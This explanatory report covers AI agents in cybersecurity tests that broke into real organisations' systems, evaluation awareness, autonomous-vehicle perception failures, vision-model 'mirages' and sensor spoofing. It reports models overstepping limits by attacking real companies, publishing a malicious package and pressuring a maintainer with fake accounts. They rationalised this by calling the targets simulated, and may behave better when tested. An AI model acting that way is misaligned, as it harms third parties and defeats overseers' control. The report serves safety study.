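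Most simulations differ from live systems in ways an agent could detect. For example, a reply may arrive faster than a distant server could send it, or all the customers may write in the same polished style. An agent can judge whether its environment is real from these differences and from what its developers told it, but neither is fully reliable. Developers can be wrong about their own set-up. Live systems also give odd replies, so an oddity is evidence of a simulation only if it is more common in simulations than in live systems. Realistic details are weaker evidence of a live system than they seem, because designers of security tests include them on purpose.

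### Two signs against an instruction

Suppose an agent's instructions say it is in a simulation, and the agent therefore considers this 99% likely. The odds that its environment is real are then 1 to 99. The agent next sees a sign that is 20 times more likely to appear in a live system than in a simulation. By Bayes' rule, the odds become 20 to 99, which is a probability of about 17%. A second, independent sign of the same strength makes the odds 400 to 99, or about 80%. A third would raise the probability to about 99%.

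If the agent dismisses each sign because a good simulation would include it, it is treating the sign as equally likely in real and simulated environments. The probability of "real" therefore stays at 1% however many signs appear.

That reasoning has some basis, because a perfect replica of the internet would produce every sign. But a perfect replica is a separate possibility that needs its own prior. Suppose it gets 1 of the 99 percentage points and ordinary simulations get the other 98. After two signs, "real" and "replica" each have a probability of about 45%, and ordinary simulations have 11%. More signs of this kind would never separate the first two, so the answer depends on how likely a replica was to begin with. Copying the whole internet would be enormously expensive, while misconfigured networks are common. If the replica starts out 100 times less likely than a live connection, two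 signs again raise the probability of "real" to about 80%.

An agent should also be willing to stop an attack even when it is probably in an exercise. If attacking a real company is 100 times as bad as abandoning an exercise, the agent should stop once the probability that the company is real exceeds about 1%.

### The incidents disclosed in July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 30 July 2026) describes how Anthropic then checked its own records for similar cases, reviewing 141,006 runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. In six of these runs, across three incidents, a model broke into the systems of a real organisation.

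Each task was a *capture-the-flag* exercise, in which the model has to break into a machine in a fictional scenario and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The prompts described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but set no limits on where the model could search. The machines did have internet access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment. Anthropic ran the models without its usual safeguards against misuse to measure their full abilities.

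Six runs in 141,006 does not measure how often the models misjudge such situations, because a model that stays inside the test never has to judge whether an outside system is real. The search also missed a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic discovered in August and which brought the total to seven runs. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

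In one of the incidents disclosed in July, the fictional target had almost the same name as a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't complete the exercise as intended, found the real company online and broke in. It did this in four runs, obtaining passwords and access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four, it eventually recognised in its written reasoning that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason. In two, it argued that the real company must be part of the exercise.

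Opus 4.7 had therefore judged correctly that the company was real, but misjudged whether it had permission to attack. When Anthropic inserted questions into the transcript, the model answered 89% of the time that the company was real and 75% of the time that the attack was authorised. When asked who had authorised it, the model acknowledged every time that it had no authorisation.

### Genuine certificates and the year 2026

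Claude Mythos 5 planned to publish a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry from which programmers install Python code, and wait for the fictional company's machines to install it. Early in the run, it wrote that this would be an unacceptable attack if the internet were real. It then decided that the internet was simulated. It did not recognise the certificate authorities (organisations that vouch for the identity of websites) behind its connections, although they were genuine. The systems also gave the year as 2026, and the model took this as proof that someone had staged the environment, although the year was correct.

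A model learns about certificate authorities from its training data, so it may not recognize a genuine one that is new or rarely mentioned. An unfamiliar authority is still some evidence of a simulation, though far from proof, because a test environment may intercept connections and issue its own certificates. If a model were twice as likely to see an unfamiliar authority in a simulation as in a live system, seeing one would lower the probability that the environment is real from 17% to 9%.

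The date on a system's clock is hardly evidence of whether the system is real. People use a model for months or years after its training data end, so nearly every live system will show a date later than the training data. A simulation usually shows the current date too, because it runs on a computer with an ordinary clock. Mythos 5 apparently assumed that the present was the period it knew from training, so a correct clock looked wrong to it. Anthropic found the same mistake in a later simulated test, where a model argued that certificates on the real internet would have dates from 2025.

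Mythos 5 spent most of the run trying to open an account on the registry. It needed an email address, which required a phone number, so it tried to find money for one. Anthropic comments that a person would probably have realised by then that this was no longer just an exercise. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. Through one of them, the model obtained a security company's credentials and used them to get further into the company's systems. When automated scanners installed the package, the model described them as scripted actors in the exercise.

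Anthropic later showed each tool result from this run to separate copies of Mythos 5, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of the results to be evidence of a real system. During the run, the model clearly described the evidence as real in its reasoning after about 1% of its actions. It called the evidence part of the simulation after 72% of them and didn't address the question after the other 27%.

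The model had therefore received the information and could interpret it correctly in isolation. Part of the gap may be reasonable, because the copies hadn't seen the prompt that called the environment a simulation. But a few strong, independent signs that the environment is real should outweigh even an instruction that makes a simulation 99% likely, and this run lasted nearly 1,900 actions.

### A model that tested its surroundings

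The third incident disclosed in July involved an unreleased research model. Its target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours, and the model reached the internet while looking for the machine. The model then ran tests to find out whether the internet was real, and deliberated for about 50,000 tokens.

The evidence about whether the environment was real seemed mixed. A certificate authority matched the genuine one exactly, but a well-known public data store was missing, and one reply arrived in 0.155 seconds, which the model considered too fast for a real connection. The model concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the internet. It then scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. Later, it noticed that the machine belonged to a cloud account unconnected with the exercise, concluded that the company was real, and stopped.

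This model weighed the question much more carefully than Mythos 5, but its reading of the evidence was still lopsided. In its reasoning, it counted 31% of the evidence from this period as signs of a real system, while a separate copy that saw each item alone counted 66%. When Anthropic reran the deliberation, the model decided on "simulation" 75% of the time, so its mistake wasn't due to chance. When questioned later, it always admitted at least some bias.

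### What made the models stop

A model's written reasoning doesn't prove what caused its actions. Anthropic therefore edited the transcripts at important points, let the models continue from there, and measured how often they kept acting on outside systems:

| Model | Change to the transcript | Kept acting on outside systems |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | None | 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | Record showing that the company had existed for years | 67% |
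| Opus 4.7 | Notice on the company's system forbidding access | 23%, mostly only reading |
| Opus 4.7 | Operator's note forbidding access | 0% |
| Mythos 5 | None | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Further signs of a live system | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Explicit statement that the host was live | 0% by the original route |
| Research model | None | 94.5% |
| Research model | Real company's name replaced by an invented one | 100% |
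| Research model | Its own reasoning edited to say that the target was real | 0% |

The percentages aren't comparable across models, because the replays started from different situations and counted different actions, but within each model they show which information mattered. More evidence that the company was real made no difference to Opus 4.7, which had already judged it real, but evidence that Opus 4.7 lacked permission did. The research model nearly always continued unless its reasoning included an explicit statement that the target was real, so its decision to stop in the original run was probably luck.

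The result for Mythos 5 is the most worrying. When replays included further signs of a live system, the share in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, yet it was just as likely to continue. In one exchange, the model put the probability that its target was real at 5%. When the questioner asked why it was continuing, it lowered its estimate to 1 or 2% and kept going. If a model revises its estimate to fit a plan it has already chosen, better evidence about its surroundings won't make it much safer.

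Mythos 5 also seems to have become more committed to the plan as it pursued it. A reminder to stay within the task's scope stopped the model in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing in the transcript, but in only 40% when the model had taken three more turns after it.

It is less clear whether the model internally represented the internet as real. Anthropic used a tool that translates a network's internal activity into sentences. For 44 of the 234 actions in which Mythos 5 explicitly called its surroundings simulated, the translation contained a sign that the surroundings were real. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because the translations can contain false details. The replays also have limits, since another Claude model simulated the tool results in the longer ones and AI graders classified most of the outcomes.

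### A faulty test or faulty judgement

In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values and judgement. The prompts contained a false statement, and the models had arguably drawn a reasonable conclusion from it. This explains why the break-ins were possible, why all of them happened in environments from the same supplier, and why a model would at first take a real system for a simulated one. Anthropic thinks none of the break-ins would have happened if the machines had been offline as intended.

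A faulty set-up can also explain the fourth incident fairly well. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but a fault in the test software prevented it from stopping. It tried to give up seven more times and, between attempts, broke into another organisation's machine, which it took to be part of the exercise. When the instructions offered a way to end the task without penalty, the research model also gave up in every replay, within four turns of losing its target.

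The false prompt doesn't explain why Opus 4.7 continued after recognising a real company, or why Mythos 5 dismissed so many signs that it could interpret correctly in isolation. In September, Anthropic revised its assessment and blamed recklessness and *biased reasoning*, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies its actions. It also said it shouldn't have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote.

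Training is one possible source of the bias. Much of it takes place in simulated environments, where "this is a simulation" is the correct conclusion, so models may adopt that conclusion whenever they are unsure. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model justified reckless or dishonest actions by saying, correctly, that the website or application was simulated. But Anthropic found no definite cause, and this behaviour became rarer as training went on.

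Another case separates the two explanations better, because nobody had mistakenly told the model that it was offline. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for an exercise on a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the most detailed case, it wrongly assumed that a stranger's software project belonged to its target, submitted malicious code, and used fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that, in its reasoning, the model called the maintainers part of the simulation but described other users in the same conversation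 as real.

When researchers replayed that run, Mythos 5 started the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models, according to Kumari in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. This difference suggests that the situation alone did not cause the behavior. Warnings had more effect before the attack began than after. Infobae reports that editing Mythos 5's notes to say that real people could be harmed cut its rate of starting the attack from 83% to 13%. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in 2% of replays, and in only 5% when researchers added explicit evidence that the developers were real.

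The faulty set-up made the break-ins from Irregular's environment possible, but it doesn't explain how the models handled the evidence afterwards. That assessment relies heavily on Anthropic's own analysis. The company has given METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, wide access for a separate investigation. Two later METR publications cover other matters. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assesses only that risk report. METR's report of 5 November concerns AI-assisted research at Anthropic and is separate from the investigation of the incidents, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

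### Recognising a test

Models can also make the opposite mistake of taking a test for real use, but they often detect that they are being evaluated, which METR (2026) calls *evaluation awareness*. In an early example from 2024, Claude 3 Opus was asked to find a sentence about pizza toppings in a collection of unrelated documents. Because the sentence didn't fit its surroundings, the model remarked without prompting that someone might have put it there as a test.

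In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) measured how well models can tell tests from real use. Models rated how likely each of 1,000 prompts and transcripts was to come from a test. The items came from 61 datasets, including public benchmarks, real conversations and records of agents at work. The score was the probability that a randomly chosen test item gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen item from real use, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, and people scored 0.92. Both models and people did better on the agent records than on chats.

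Models can sometimes also tell what a test is for. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) cites work by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet recognised tests of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) and often understood their exact purpose.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained probes on the internal activity of six models to distinguish test prompts from prompts in real use. In every model, the probe at the best layer scored above 0.7 on the same scale. All six models therefore encode some difference between the two sets of prompts, though not necessarily whether a prompt is a test.

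The difference could be in format. A question with four lettered answers usually comes from a benchmark, while a message full of typing errors usually comes from a person. A model that has learned these patterns would do well on a mixed collection without detecting anything about its present situation. If a student pastes an exam question into a chatbot, the text may be identical to a benchmark item, in which case no reader could tell the real use from the test by the text alone.

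A good score on such a collection also doesn't carry over directly to ordinary use. If tests are rare, most of the conversations that a model flags as tests will be real, just as most of the obstacle detector's alarms were false. A model that behaved recklessly whenever it thought it was being tested would then be reckless mostly with real users.

Researchers could test whether a model recognises its setting by giving it the same task, with the same wording and format, in a live system and in a simulation. This is feasible for harmless tasks, but nobody can ethically run the live half of an experiment on cyberattacks. Anthropic therefore built simulated versions of the incidents. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. Whenever the newer models took such an action, they had first written,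 correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. One possible clue was that an AI model had written the messages that supposedly came from people.

These results could overstate the danger if the newer models would hold back in an environment they believed was real. They could also understate it, since a model that suspects a test may behave well for its observers. Anthropic and AISI disagree about how much of the newer models' better behaviour comes from recognising the evaluation and how much from improved training, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Researchers could investigate this by removing the clues that a simulation is a test, one at a time. If the models behave worse as the simulation becomes more convincing, their good behaviour depended at least partly on recognising the test.

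## Errors and missing input that the system does not notice

An AI system can act on a wrong estimate with no sign that the estimate is wrong. If glare hides a pedestrian from a car's camera, the system may classify the road as clear with the same confidence as if nobody were there.

### How one error leads to another

Perception errors affect a car's behaviour in different ways:

| Error | Example | Likely consequence |
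|---|---|---|
| Missed object | The car doesn't detect a pedestrian | It doesn't brake |
| False detection | It takes a cloud of steam for an obstacle | It brakes for nothing, and the car behind may hit it |
| Wrong label | It takes a pedestrian for a parked vehicle | It expects no movement |
| Wrong position | It places a pedestrian a metre too far from its lane | It passes too close |
| Wrong account of an event | It registers a collision but misjudges where the other party is | It responds to an accident that didn't happen |

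A driving system usually works in stages. It detects objects in each sensor reading, links the detections over time into *tracks*, predicts where each object will go, and plans a path that avoids the predicted positions. If the lidar measured a person but the planner receives only "parked vehicle, next lane", the planner can't detect the error, because an earlier stage has discarded the information it would need.

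How well a system can predict an object's movement depends heavily on how long it has tracked the object. Suppose a pedestrian crosses the road at 1.4 metres per second and each measurement of her position has an error of 0.1 metres. Two measurements a tenth of a second apart give her speed with an error of about 1.4 metres per second, which is as large as the speed itself, so the system can't tell whether she is moving. With two seconds between the measurements, the error falls to 0.07 metres per second. If the system drops the track and starts a new one, its first speed estimate is again nearly useless.

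### A pedestrian with changing labels

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents in the United States, published its findings in 2019. The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 110 metres away, and the lidar detected her shortly afterwards. The software never identified her as a pedestrian:

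| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle, alternating with unknown object | Stationary, alternating with moving along the next lane |
| From 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

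Each time the label changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. It treated unknown objects as stationary and predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in the next lane would continue along that lane. Uber also hadn't designed it to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The sensors recorded her moving steadily across the road for several seconds, but the software kept discarding the earlier positions that would have revealed this movement.

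When the software finally predicted a collision, it didn't brake. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency manoeuvres so that the car wouldn't react to false alarms. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision, and otherwise it would warn the safety driver and slow down gradually. The driver's phone had distracted her throughout the trip. If the car had braked at 7 m/s² as soon as the software predicted the collision, it would have slowed from about 70 to about 25 km/h over the remaining 23 metres. It hit Herzberg at about 63 km/h.

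### A collision in the wrong place

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car hit her too and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 6 metres, at up to 12 km/h. She survived with severe injuries.

According to a January 2024 analysis by Exponent, an engineering firm hired by Cruise's lawyers, most of the woman's body was hidden just before the impact from the sensors that the software used to detect objects, and the software didn't track her consistently. The software registered the collision but placed her at the side of the car, when she was in front of it. Cruise had programmed its cars to pull over after a side collision of this kind, so the car drove on.

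The missing information explains the wrong location at the moment of impact, but not what followed. A wide-angle camera on the left side showed her feet and lower legs from the impact until the car's final stop. The software briefly detected the legs but didn't classify or track them. The car stopped because one wheel was turning at a different speed from the others, and the software mistook this for a mechanical fault. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known that some collision had occurred and wouldn't have driven on without checking.

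A car that has hit something and lost track of it can choose a safer action without knowing exactly what happened. Staying still is safer because moving might kill someone, even if the stopped car might block a lane. Cruise later recalled the software in its 950 cars and changed it so that they would stay still after more kinds of collision.

### Descriptions of images that never arrived

A vision-language model can describe a picture in detail when it has received no picture. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) put 200 questions about images to models such as GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 without attaching any images. They counted an answer as a *mirage* if it neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed uncertainty. On average, more than 60% of answers were mirages. When they added a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence, the rate rose to between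 90% and 100% for most models.

The descriptions were often very specific. Gemini 3 Pro counted 98 people in a non-existent crowd and read out a Texas number plate. When asked what tissue a microscope slide showed, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. These details can only have come from the models' priors, since they had received no image.

Those priors lean towards illness in medical questions. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from each of five kinds of medical image 200 times, with a prompt that falsely stated that one image was attached. "Normal" was among the most common answers, but the model named diseases, including heart attacks and melanoma, much more often overall. So if a patient's photograph of a mole fails to upload, the model may report a cancer, and a doctor who reads only the report cannot tell that the image was missing.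 Models noticed the missing image more often in ordinary chat apps than through an API, but a line stating that there was one attachment largely removed the difference.

### High scores without the pictures

Asadi and colleagues also ran four models on six visual benchmarks with the images removed. On average, the models kept 70–80% of the accuracy they had with the images. This figure overstates how much they could infer from the text, because random guessing also earns points. On the academic test MMMU-Pro, which has four options per question, GPT-5.1 answered about 48% correctly without images and 76% with them, so it kept 63% of its accuracy. If we subtract from both scores the 25% that guessing would give, the figure falls to 45%.

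They also state that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images exceeded the gain from adding them. Some of their counts contradict this: Gemini 3 Pro answered 32% of the questions in MicroVQA, a microscopy test, correctly without images and gained about 37 percentage points with them. The counts may come from a different run. Either way, a large share of the answers didn't require the images.

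Asadi and colleagues took a small language model that cannot process images and trained it on 100,000 public questions and answers from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray test. On questions it had not been trained on, the model beat all the leading vision-language models they compared it with, and radiologists by more than 10% on average.

A model can answer questions about X-rays without seeing them if the wording of the questions gives away the answers. For example, the correct option might usually be the most specific one, or a certain disease might nearly always be correct when it appears among the options. The radiologists had not studied 100,000 questions from the same test, so they had little chance to learn such patterns. A high score on this test is therefore poor evidence of an ability to read X-rays, but the result doesn't show that a model ignores an X-ray when it has one.

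GPT-5.1 was less accurate when Asadi and colleagues told it that the image was missing and asked it to guess than when it answered as if it had an image. On MMMU-Pro, it did worse in 23 of 30 subjects and better in five. The question text was the same, so the model had the same information in both cases. The researchers suggest that a model relies on reasons it can state when told to guess, but also uses hidden patterns from its training when it answers as if it had an image. They haven't tested this explanation by examining the network's internals. The instruction to guess also asked for a written reason, which could have affected the answers by itself.

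Benchmark designers often ask models to guess to find questions that don't require the image, and this result suggests that this method misses many of those questions. Asadi and colleagues removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without an image and without being told to guess. This eliminated about three quarters of each of three benchmarks. On the remaining MicroVQA questions, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% with the images, less than random guessing among five options would give. The filter removes lucky guesses and keeps questions whose wording misleads the models, so the remaining scores are useful for comparing those three models but are a poor measure of how well any of them can see.

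### Detecting and reducing mirages

In June 2026, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues looked for signs of this behaviour inside two open models that did receive the image (*Mirage Probes*). They labelled an answer "mirage-like" if the model gave the same answer in similar words without the image. A simple probe of the models' internal activity identified such answers 57–75% of the time in a balanced set, where guessing would give 50%. A probe that used the difference between matched examples reached 71–97%, but a monitor in daily use has no matched example to compare.

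The label is also an imperfect stand-in, because a model may use the picture and still give the answer that the text alone would have suggested. Ben-Levi and colleagues propose two mechanisms. In the first, the model answers from the text, and in the second, it forms an internal representation of a picture that doesn't exist. Removing clues from the text would reduce only the first. They leave to future work the experiments that could establish this.

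Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, published in October, trace mirages to the way developers train models. Training rewards a model for assigning a high probability to the correct answer $A$, given the question $Q$ and the image $V$. The most that a model can lose by ignoring the image completely is

$$I(A;V\mid Q)$$

bits per answer. If the text already makes one of two answers 90% likely, this is less than half a bit. Ordinary training data also contain no blank or mismatched images, so nothing teaches the model to decline.

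Their method shows the model each training question with the right image, a blank image, a wrong image of the same kind and an unrelated image. The model learns to answer in the first case and to decline in the others. Before this, a separate training step teaches it to match questions with the right images. Across 15 training runs on ten models, the share of mirages on blank or wrong images fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. The averages for four runs of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, show where the errors remain:

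| Outcome | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mirage with a blank image | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Mirage with an unrelated image | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Mirage with a wrong image of the right kind | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Refusal to answer about a valid image | 2.6% | 14.8% |

The training that brought the improvement also made the models refuse some valid images. The refusal rate varied a lot between runs that differed only in their random starting point. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it ranged from 3.5% to 25%. In one run of another model, it was 44.3%, and accuracy fell from 52.9% before the training to 35.9%.

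Adding only blank images to the training data is not enough. A version of Qwen trained only on valid and blank images declined every blank image but produced mirages for 92% of the wrong ones. Ahmed and colleagues also tried a separate program that compares the image with the question and blocks mismatches. It matched the trained model's mirage rate of 6% and rejected slightly fewer valid images. However, the trained model correctly answered 45% of questions about valid images, compared with 38% with the separate program.

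These rates rely on an AI judge, and human checks showed that it overcounted mirages. Most of the models were also much smaller than the leading commercial ones. Some wrong images are hard for anyone to recognise as wrong. When the wrong image was of the right kind, two people labelling the answers disagreed on a third of them.

### Words from silence

Speech recognisers sometimes write sentences when nobody is speaking. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) found that about 1% of transcriptions by OpenAI's Whisper contained phrases or whole sentences that nobody had said. This happened more often with speakers who have aphasia, a language disorder that can cause long pauses. A recogniser of this type predicts each word from both the sound and the words before it. During a pause, the sound contains almost no information about the next word, so the prediction depends mainly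 on the word patterns the recogniser learned in training.

Whisper's safeguard against inventing text when there is no speech relies on the same network that produces the text. The network estimates the probability that a stretch of sound contains no speech. By default, OpenAI's published code discards the text if this probability is above 60%, unless the network also assigned a high enough probability to the words. The code can therefore keep a fluent invented sentence even when the estimated probability of no speech is high. A separate voice detector can remove silent stretches before Whisper receives them, but it may also remove quiet speech, which leaves a gap in the transcript.

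### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers and brakes while the driver supervises. It relies only on cameras, so Tesla added a *degradation detection system*, which is supposed to warn the driver when poor visibility impairs the cameras. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), began investigating this system in October 2024 after four reported crashes. On 18 March 2026 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage that can lead to a recall. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one fatal, and covers about 3.2 million vehicles.

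NHTSA found that in the crashes it reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. It found more such crashes in Tesla's answers. In each of these, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it, so the monitor and the perception software failed in the same situations.

The published summaries don't establish whether the vehicles ahead were visible in the camera images. Better software could have detected them if they were, but if dust or glare had hidden them completely, the software could at most have detected that visibility was too short. An investigator would need the raw frames to determine which happened. NHTSA asked Tesla for the videos in a letter dated 2 July 2026, *Information Request ID EA26002-01*.

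Tesla began to develop an update to the detection system in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, which doesn't mean that it would have prevented them. The analysis implies no benefit in the other six. NHTSA says that its concern extends to the updated system, and in March it didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

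Tesla has also said that a technique it calls "direct photon counting" eliminates the effect of glare. If this means the network uses less heavily processed camera data, it could recover some faint detail, but not from pixels that the sun has saturated. NHTSA has asked for a technical description and test results.

The count of nine crashes is probably too low, because Tesla told NHTSA that gaps in its data and labelling prevented it from uniformly identifying all crashes with FSD engaged. The count also can't be used to work out how often the system fails without knowing how many times it handled fog or glare successfully. The July letter includes requests for monthly mileage and for counts of the detection system's correct alerts, false alarms and misses.

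In the letter, NHTSA also asks about an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of what a camera-only system can't detect. It also asks about a 2024 update that changed the colour of the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Even a correct detection is of little use if the driver doesn't notice the alert. Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), written after a crash in October, describes the investigation as ongoing.

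### What an input monitor has to detect

Ordinary software can easily catch some input failures. It can check that a file exists, that its time stamp is recent and that the image isn't uniformly black. It can also detect a frozen camera by comparing frames. Random noise makes every new frame slightly different, so two identical frames in a row almost certainly mean that the picture has stopped updating.

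Degraded images are harder to detect, because whether an image is good enough depends on the task. Fog reduces the contrast of an object at distance $d$ to about $e^{-3d/V}$ of its value in clear air, where $V$ is the visibility. If the visibility is 100 metres, a dark car keeps 22% of its contrast at 50 metres and 5% at 100 metres. This may be enough for a car at 40 km/h but not for one on a motorway. A useful monitor therefore has to estimate the distance at which the system can still detect an obstacle and compare it with the car's stopping distance.

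To detect poor visibility, a driving system has to look for something that should be visible. If a map places a road sign 80 metres ahead and the camera can't find it, visibility is probably below 80 metres. Radar can provide a similar check if it registers a vehicle where the camera shows none. Counting the objects that the perception software has found doesn't work, because a foggy road with an undetected car on it gives the same count as an empty road.

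A monitor that gives an alert in most fog tests may still give none when the perception software fails, so engineers need to measure how often it gives an alert in those cases. Suppose a car meets a stopped vehicle in fog 1,000 times, the perception software misses the vehicle 20 times, and the monitor gives an alert in 900 of the 1,000 cases. The 20 misses could all be among the 900 cases with an alert, or all among the 100 without one. If the monitor uses the same camera and learned from the same training images as the perception software, many of the misses may well be among the 100.

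Alerts also have to come early and be right often enough that drivers take them seriously. At 100 km/h, a driver who needs four seconds to take over travels 111 metres first. If visibility is poor 1% of the time, and the monitor detects 95% of those cases but also raises false alarms in 2% of the others, only about a third of its alerts will be genuine. Raising the alert threshold reduces false alarms, but genuine alerts then come later or less often. A car that slows down by itself when the monitor's result is uncertain depends less on the driver's reaction.

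Asadi and colleagues suggest testing a model that answers questions about images by asking the question again without the image and comparing the answers. If the answers match, there is no evidence that the image contributed, though the answer may still be right. This check can reveal that a model ignores its input, but not that a hospital sent the wrong patient's X-ray. That image is sharp and recent, and the model's answer depends on it, so only the patient's details in the hospital's records would reveal the error.

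## False inputs made to look genuine

*Spoofing* means deliberately giving a system a false reading that looks genuine. When a hospital sends a model the wrong patient's X-ray, by contrast, it is usually an accident. Spoofing is harder to guard against than fog or glare because an attacker can study the system's checks and choose an input that passes them.

### The scene, the sensor and the channel

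An attacker can change the scene a camera records, for example by putting a sticker on a stop sign. The camera still works correctly, but it records the altered scene. For a software agent that works from screenshots, the scene is whatever appears on the screen, so an attacker can alter it by placing a message on a web page.

An attacker can deceive a sensor without changing the scene by sending light, sound or radio waves into it, for example to make a lidar register an obstacle on an empty road. An attacker can also alter the data after it leaves the sensor, for example by replacing live video with an old recording. Which defences can work depends on where the false input enters. Checking whether a file was changed after recording can reveal an edited picture but not a misleading sticker on a road sign, because the camera recorded the sticker accurately.

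Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 121 papers on attacks against self-driving cars, ground robots and drones. ("SoK" stands for "systematization of knowledge", a common label for reviews in computer security.) They explain how false signals arise in every sensor in this table except the microphone:

| Sensor | How a false reading can arise |
|---|---|
| Camera | Strong light hides detail, a projector adds shapes, and infrared light that people can't see may still register. Sound can shake the parts that stabilise the picture. |
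| Microphone | A loudspeaker produces the same pressure changes as a voice. |
| Lidar | A laser pulse from another source arrives when the sensor is waiting for an echo. |
| Radar | A radio signal resembles the radar's own echo. Its delay sets the apparent distance and its frequency the apparent speed. |
| Inertial sensor | Sound makes the tiny moving parts inside vibrate, and the sensor reports this as motion. |
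| GNSS receiver | A transmitter imitates the satellites' signals, and the arrival times lead to a false position. |

A microphone can also record speech that nobody nearby could hear. Its electronics slightly distort strong signals, which mixes their frequencies, so two ultrasonic tones 1,000 Hz apart can leave a 1,000 Hz tone in the recording. Filtering out ultrasound afterwards doesn't remove this tone, because it is at an ordinary speech frequency.

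Each method has practical limits. A lidar pulse that arrives 100 nanoseconds before the real echo places a surface 15 metres too near, but imitating a whole car takes many such pulses from the right directions, and a closer car takes more. Newer lidars also vary the timing of their pulses, so an attacker can't easily predict when an echo is due. Sound attacks on inertial sensors need a close, well-aimed source, and Zhang and colleagues note that background noise and the sensor's mounting can defeat these attacks.

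### From a false reading to a wrong movement

A false reading is dangerous only if it changes what the vehicle does. Zhang and colleagues therefore followed each attack through detection, tracking, prediction and planning, and recorded the conditions needed at each stage for the error to continue. Whether an error changes the vehicle's behavior depends mostly on how precisely the attacker controls the error, how many frames in a row it lasts, and how close to the vehicle it appears.

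Suppose an attacker wants a car to brake hard for a vehicle that doesn't exist.

1. *Detection.* The lidar has to register enough false points, in a suitable arrangement, for the software to detect a vehicle.
2. *Fusion.* If the car also has a camera, the lidar's evidence has to outweigh the picture of an empty road.
3. *Tracking.* The false vehicle has to appear in enough consecutive frames for the software to start a track.
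4. *Planning.* The vehicle has to be in the car's path, or about to enter it.

If each step succeeded 70% of the time, independently of the others, the whole attack would work about 24% of the time.

Faking a vehicle less than 5 metres away is difficult, because a real one would produce a dense cloud of points. But a false vehicle further away can also make the car brake if it seems to be moving towards the car's path. The later stages then amplify the error, because the prediction software extends that movement and calculates a collision, and the planner brakes.

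Later processing can remove the effect of a false input. Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, smooths the paths of objects and may make no prediction for one that is hardly moving. One published attack used small detection errors to make a parked car look as if it were about to drive off. Zhang and colleagues point out that Apollo wouldn't predict any movement for such a car, so the attack would fail at that step.

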